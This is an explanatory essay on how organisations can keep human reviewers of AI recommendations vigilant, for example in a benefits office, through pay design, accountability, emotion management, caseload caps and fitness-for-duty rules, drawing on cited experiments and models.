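A better review screen does little for a reviewer who loses money by checking files carefully or is at the end of a twelve-hour day. An organisation can also change what it pays her for, whom she answers to, how she manages her feelings and how much work she takes on. One experiment described below tested pay in AI-assisted decisions. The evidence on accountability comes mostly from older automated aids, and that on managing feelings and limiting hours comes from tasks and jobs without AI.

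### Why vigilance costs more as the AI improves

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that a more accurate AI makes careful oversight more expensive, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that people who review a reliable AI spend their effort on outputs that are almost always correct, so an organisation has to pay them more and more to keep checking. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a result that includes Bastani and Cachon's as a special case.

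In this model, the employer can't see how hard a reviewer checks. It sees only whether her final decision is right, and pays her accordingly. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer's effort, e, is the share of its errors that she corrects. Then:

chance that the final decision is right = 1 − p + p × e

Her effort affects only the last term, which shrinks as the AI improves. Suppose the benefits office pays her R euros for each correct decision, and the time and tedium of her effort are equivalent to losing ½e² euros per case. She does best when a little more effort would cost as much as it earns, which happens when e = R × p. To get her to catch 60% of the errors, the office must therefore pay 0.6 ÷ p euros for each correct decision.

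| AI outputs that are wrong | Payment needed per correct decision | Average pay per case | Errors caught per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €6 | €5.76 | 60 |
| 1% | €60 | €59.76 | 6 |
| 0.1% | €600 | €599.76 | 0.6 |

In every row, the reviewer's effort is equivalent to a cost of 18 cents per case. Almost all of the money is paid for cases where the AI was right and she would have earned the payment without checking. The euro amounts depend on an invented cost of effort, but the tenfold increase from each row to the next does not.

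Spot checks don't solve the problem. If the office verifies one case in ten and pays only for those, it has to offer ten times as much for each, so the average cost stays the same. More complicated rules might help somewhat. Yin and colleagues prove that the cost of any rule based on accuracy eventually rises without limit, but the minimum they establish for complicated rules grows much more slowly. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, that minimum triples between the first row and the last, while the simple payment rises a hundredfold.

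The result also depends on the assumption that pay can never fall below zero. If the office could fine the reviewer and the AI erred 1% of the time, a €60 fine for each wrong decision would give her the same reason to check, and the fines would average only 24 cents per case. But one overlooked bank statement could cost her €60, or €600 with the most accurate AI. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, the threat of a much smaller loss made people slower without making them more accurate.

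Organisations may respond by delaying the AI, trusting it completely, or choosing a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, according to Wharton. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon suggests making inspection faster or easier, which is cheaper. In the example, halving the effort required halves the payment needed. Showing the reviewer the relevant line of the bank statement might therefore do more than a large bonus.

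### What each kind of pay rewards

| What the office pays for | How the reviewer can earn more |
|---|---|
| Each case closed | Work faster, and approve whenever objecting would take longer |
| Each AI error caught | Object more often, whether or not she has grounds |
| Each correct decision | Be right, which mostly means agreeing with a good AI |
| Each seeded error caught | Check every case, if she can't tell which errors are seeded |

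Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a rule for when a purely self-interested person will accept an AI's answer without working the case out herself:

accept if AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − (cost of effort ÷ money at stake)

The money at stake is the difference between what a reviewer gets for a right answer and a wrong one. If checking costs her 18 cents and €2 is at stake, she will defer to an AI that is up to 9 percentage points less accurate than she is. Pay per case is the same whether she is right or wrong, so a reviewer who cared only about money would accept everything. Real reviewers also care about claimants and their own standards, but under a piece rate those are their only reasons to check.

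Paying an overseer for each error she catches encourages her to reject recommendations. If she can only approve or reject them, she could collect every bonus by rejecting them all, so the office would also need to deduct pay when she rejects a correct one.

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching seeded errors because the employer decides how common those errors are. If 5% of cases contain one, a €12 bonus for each correct answer on those cases gives the reviewer in the example a reason to catch 60% of all errors. The bonus costs an average of 36 cents per case, however accurate the AI is. The office could make seeded errors hard to recognise by reusing real AI mistakes that staff had corrected. Yin and colleagues tested the method in simulations with perfectly rational reviewers, so it is still unknown whether people would respond this way.

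Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 online participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the picture themselves. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus another 3p if they had classified the picture themselves. The third earned 3p, plus 6p if they had classified the picture themselves and the AI was unsure.

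| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Pictures finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but barely changed accuracy. Some participants who were offered the bonus on every picture said they chose to "solve" pictures even when they agreed with the AI, just to collect the money. The targeted bonus looks better, particularly where people tend to beat the AI, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published significance levels suggest. The overall gain was 0.09 standard deviations, which would normally be far from significant with 60 people in each group. The targeted bonus also had the drawback of increasing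 mental load.

An hourly wage is better than a piece rate because it gives the reviewer no financial reason to hurry, though it gives her none to check either. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing volume targets that discourage scrutiny and rewarding good oversight. They also recommend against assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved.

### Being answerable for a decision

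Accountability means expecting to explain or justify a decision to someone else. Unlike a bonus for accuracy, it can apply to every case, because a supervisor can ask how the reviewer checked a claim even if the AI got it right.

In *Automation*, Linda Skitka describes an experiment she and her colleagues ran with simulated flights. 80 students monitored gauges and a map, half of them with an automated aid. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although they knew that the gauges contradicting the aid were always accurate.

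Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, held some participants accountable for their performance in a similar task. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. This suggests that accountability can reduce automation bias, at least among students in a short session.

Professional pilots didn't show the same benefit in a flight-simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation Bias*), where telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who personally felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible. Perhaps professionals already feel answerable for their flying, so an experimenter's instruction adds little.

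Another small experiment supports accountability as a safeguard. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless they were held accountable.

Accountability may also limit the effect of emotion carried over from an unrelated event. In *Sober Second Thought*, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) showed some participants a film clip that made them angry, then asked everyone to judge unrelated cases of negligence. The anger made people more punitive, but those who expected to justify their judgements relied more on the facts of the case. This improved their decisions, and a benefits office would want something similar from a reviewer who arrives angry after a quarrel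 at home.

None of these experiments used a modern AI adviser. The ones with automated aids come closest, but Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, says it is unclear whether the older findings apply to today's systems. None of the experiments repeated the anger study with AI advice of any kind.

An overseer's judgement also depends on whom she answers to. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that people sometimes decide worse when they try to anticipate what a third party wants. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, found that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know about it before they decide, don't know the audience's views, and expect questions about how they decided. A reviewer who answers to a manager with a backlog knows which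 answer the manager would like. A hostile audit could also add to the reviewer's stress.

### Managing the feeling

Naming the source of a feeling can change decisions, as it did for some anxious people in Yip and Côté's experiment. But the risky choice these people faced had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show that naming the source made them more accurate.

Reappraisal means thinking about a situation differently to change how it feels. In *Emotion Regulation and Decision Making Under Risk and Uncertainty* (2010), Heilman and colleagues induced fear and disgust and asked some participants to reappraise what they were seeing. Those participants took more risks in one gambling task and did better in the early part of another. In *Turning the Knots in Your Stomach Into Bows* (2010), Jamieson and colleagues told some students that nervous arousal can improve performance, and those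 students scored higher on a practice mathematics test. Reappraisal can therefore improve performance as well as mood, but taking more risks isn't always an improvement, and a reviewer who talked herself out of her unease about an odd file would lose a useful warning.

Short breaks have clearer effects on how people feel than on how well they work. In *"Give me a break!"*, Albulescu and colleagues (2022) combined the results of earlier studies of breaks of up to ten minutes. The breaks left people somewhat more energetic and less tired, but did not significantly improve their performance overall. A break may still be worthwhile for the reviewer's sake, but a manager shouldn't assume it will make her better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

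These experiments didn't involve AI advice or searching for someone else's errors. Outside the laboratory, the reviewer would also have to know when to use the technique, which is hard if she doesn't feel impaired. Scheduling the technique before each batch of cases would avoid that problem, but it wouldn't shorten the backlog.

### Making the work bearable

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops with 12 people who had marked student work before. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Most started re-marking every answer themselves, then found they couldn't finish. They described feeling frustrated, stressed, bored, tired or useless. Some felt so responsible for mistakes that they would have finished the work at the weekend.

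Feelings also influenced what they checked. Some said they concentrated on the answers that were easiest or most fun. One participant felt bad about taking points away from students whom the AI had marked too generously: "if I did not change it, they would have more points". That guilt is integral affect, and it may help explain why teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment left larger errors in lenient marks.

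The groups then designed their own review screens. They added reminders to take a break or stop after a set time, and ways to pick out the most important cases. One group separated finding errors from fixing them, so that reviewers wouldn't slip back into marking. Faas and colleagues didn't test whether these features helped people catch more errors, and results from 12 people working for 20 minutes can't show how months of oversight would affect reviewers.

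A caseload cap deals with the overload directly. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the basic condition for a proper review:

number of cases × time each case needs ≤ reviewer's available time

If a careful check takes 9 minutes and a reviewer has 30 hours a week for checking, she can handle 200 cases. If 260 arrive, either 60 go unread or each gets less than 7 minutes. Naito presents the condition as an untested hypothesis, but cites evidence from patent offices that is consistent with it. When promotion left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The examiners worked without AI advice, but their behaviour resembled that of a reviewer who needs increasingly strong evidence before objecting.

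With a cap on caseloads, the office still has to deal with the extra cases by hiring someone, simplifying the checks or letting claimants wait, and a long wait for benefits also does harm. But the office has to make that choice openly, instead of leaving an overloaded reviewer to make it by reading less.

Rotation is less well supported. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, to prevent fatigue and uncritical reliance on the AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends unassisted work as practice, much as pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. Neither source tests rotation, and a reviewer who changed tasks too often might never become good at any of them.

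The right to hand over a case matters when the reviewer notices that something is wrong, such as when a claimant reminds her of a relative. If she loses her fee for the case or has to justify the request to her manager, she will probably keep the case. Similar penalties would probably discourage her from overriding the AI. The World Economic Forum explains that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, human review of an automated decision counts only if the reviewer has the authority to overrule it and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data. Formal authority wasn't enough in Poland's employment services, where some managers discouraged overrides. A workable rule would let a reviewer override the AI or hand over a case without losing pay, and would use counts of false overrides only to decide what training to offer.

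### Rules that don't depend on feeling unfit

Aviation and nuclear power have regulated the condition of operators for decades. Their rules differ in how much they rely on the operator's own judgement:

| Rule | What it looks at | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| IMSAFE, a checklist for pilots | Illness, medication, stress, alcohol, fatigue and emotion | The pilot |
| US duty limits for passenger airline pilots | Hours of flying, duty and rest | The regulator, in advance |
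| US nuclear fitness-for-duty programmes | Working hours, drug and alcohol tests, colleagues' observations and the worker's own report | The regulator and the employer |

The IMSAFE self-check takes a minute and costs nothing. It works well for facts a pilot knows, such as whether she has taken a sedating medicine. It is much weaker for stress, fatigue and emotion, because they may impair the judgement she uses to answer, as seems to have happened to the short sleepers in Van Dongen and colleagues' experiment. If a reviewer feels impaired on only 3 of her 10 impaired days, an honest self-check will miss the other 7. She may also be reluctant to report those 3 if doing so costs her a day's pay.

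Fixed limits on working hours apply even when a tired person insists that he is fine. US rules generally allow a two-pilot crew 8 or 9 hours of flying in a duty period, depending on when it starts, and require 10 hours of rest beforehand. Nuclear plant operators may normally work at most 16 hours in any 24-hour period and 72 hours in any seven days.

Working hours are only a rough measure of someone's condition, since a pilot who was up all night with a sick child can still be within the limits. Airline pilots must also declare themselves fit before a flight. The nuclear rules go further and don't let an employer conclude that someone is fit just because they stayed within the limits.

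Hospital trials show that shortening shifts can increase errors as well as reduce them. Landrigan and colleagues (2004) found that junior doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule with very long shifts than on one without them. But in the team's larger trial, published in 2020, doctors made more serious errors after hospitals abolished shifts of 24 hours or more. The new schedule had left each doctor with more patients, and the increase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. None of these doctors was overseeing an AI, but a benefits office could easily make the same mistake if it shortened shifts without capping caseloads.

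For office work, a daily limit on cases may be more useful than a limit on hours, because a reviewer can be under severe pressure by eleven in the morning. A self-check could cover what the limit misses, and would work better with factual questions, because "How many hours did you sleep?" and "When did you last take a break?" are easier to answer accurately than "Are you too stressed to do this?"
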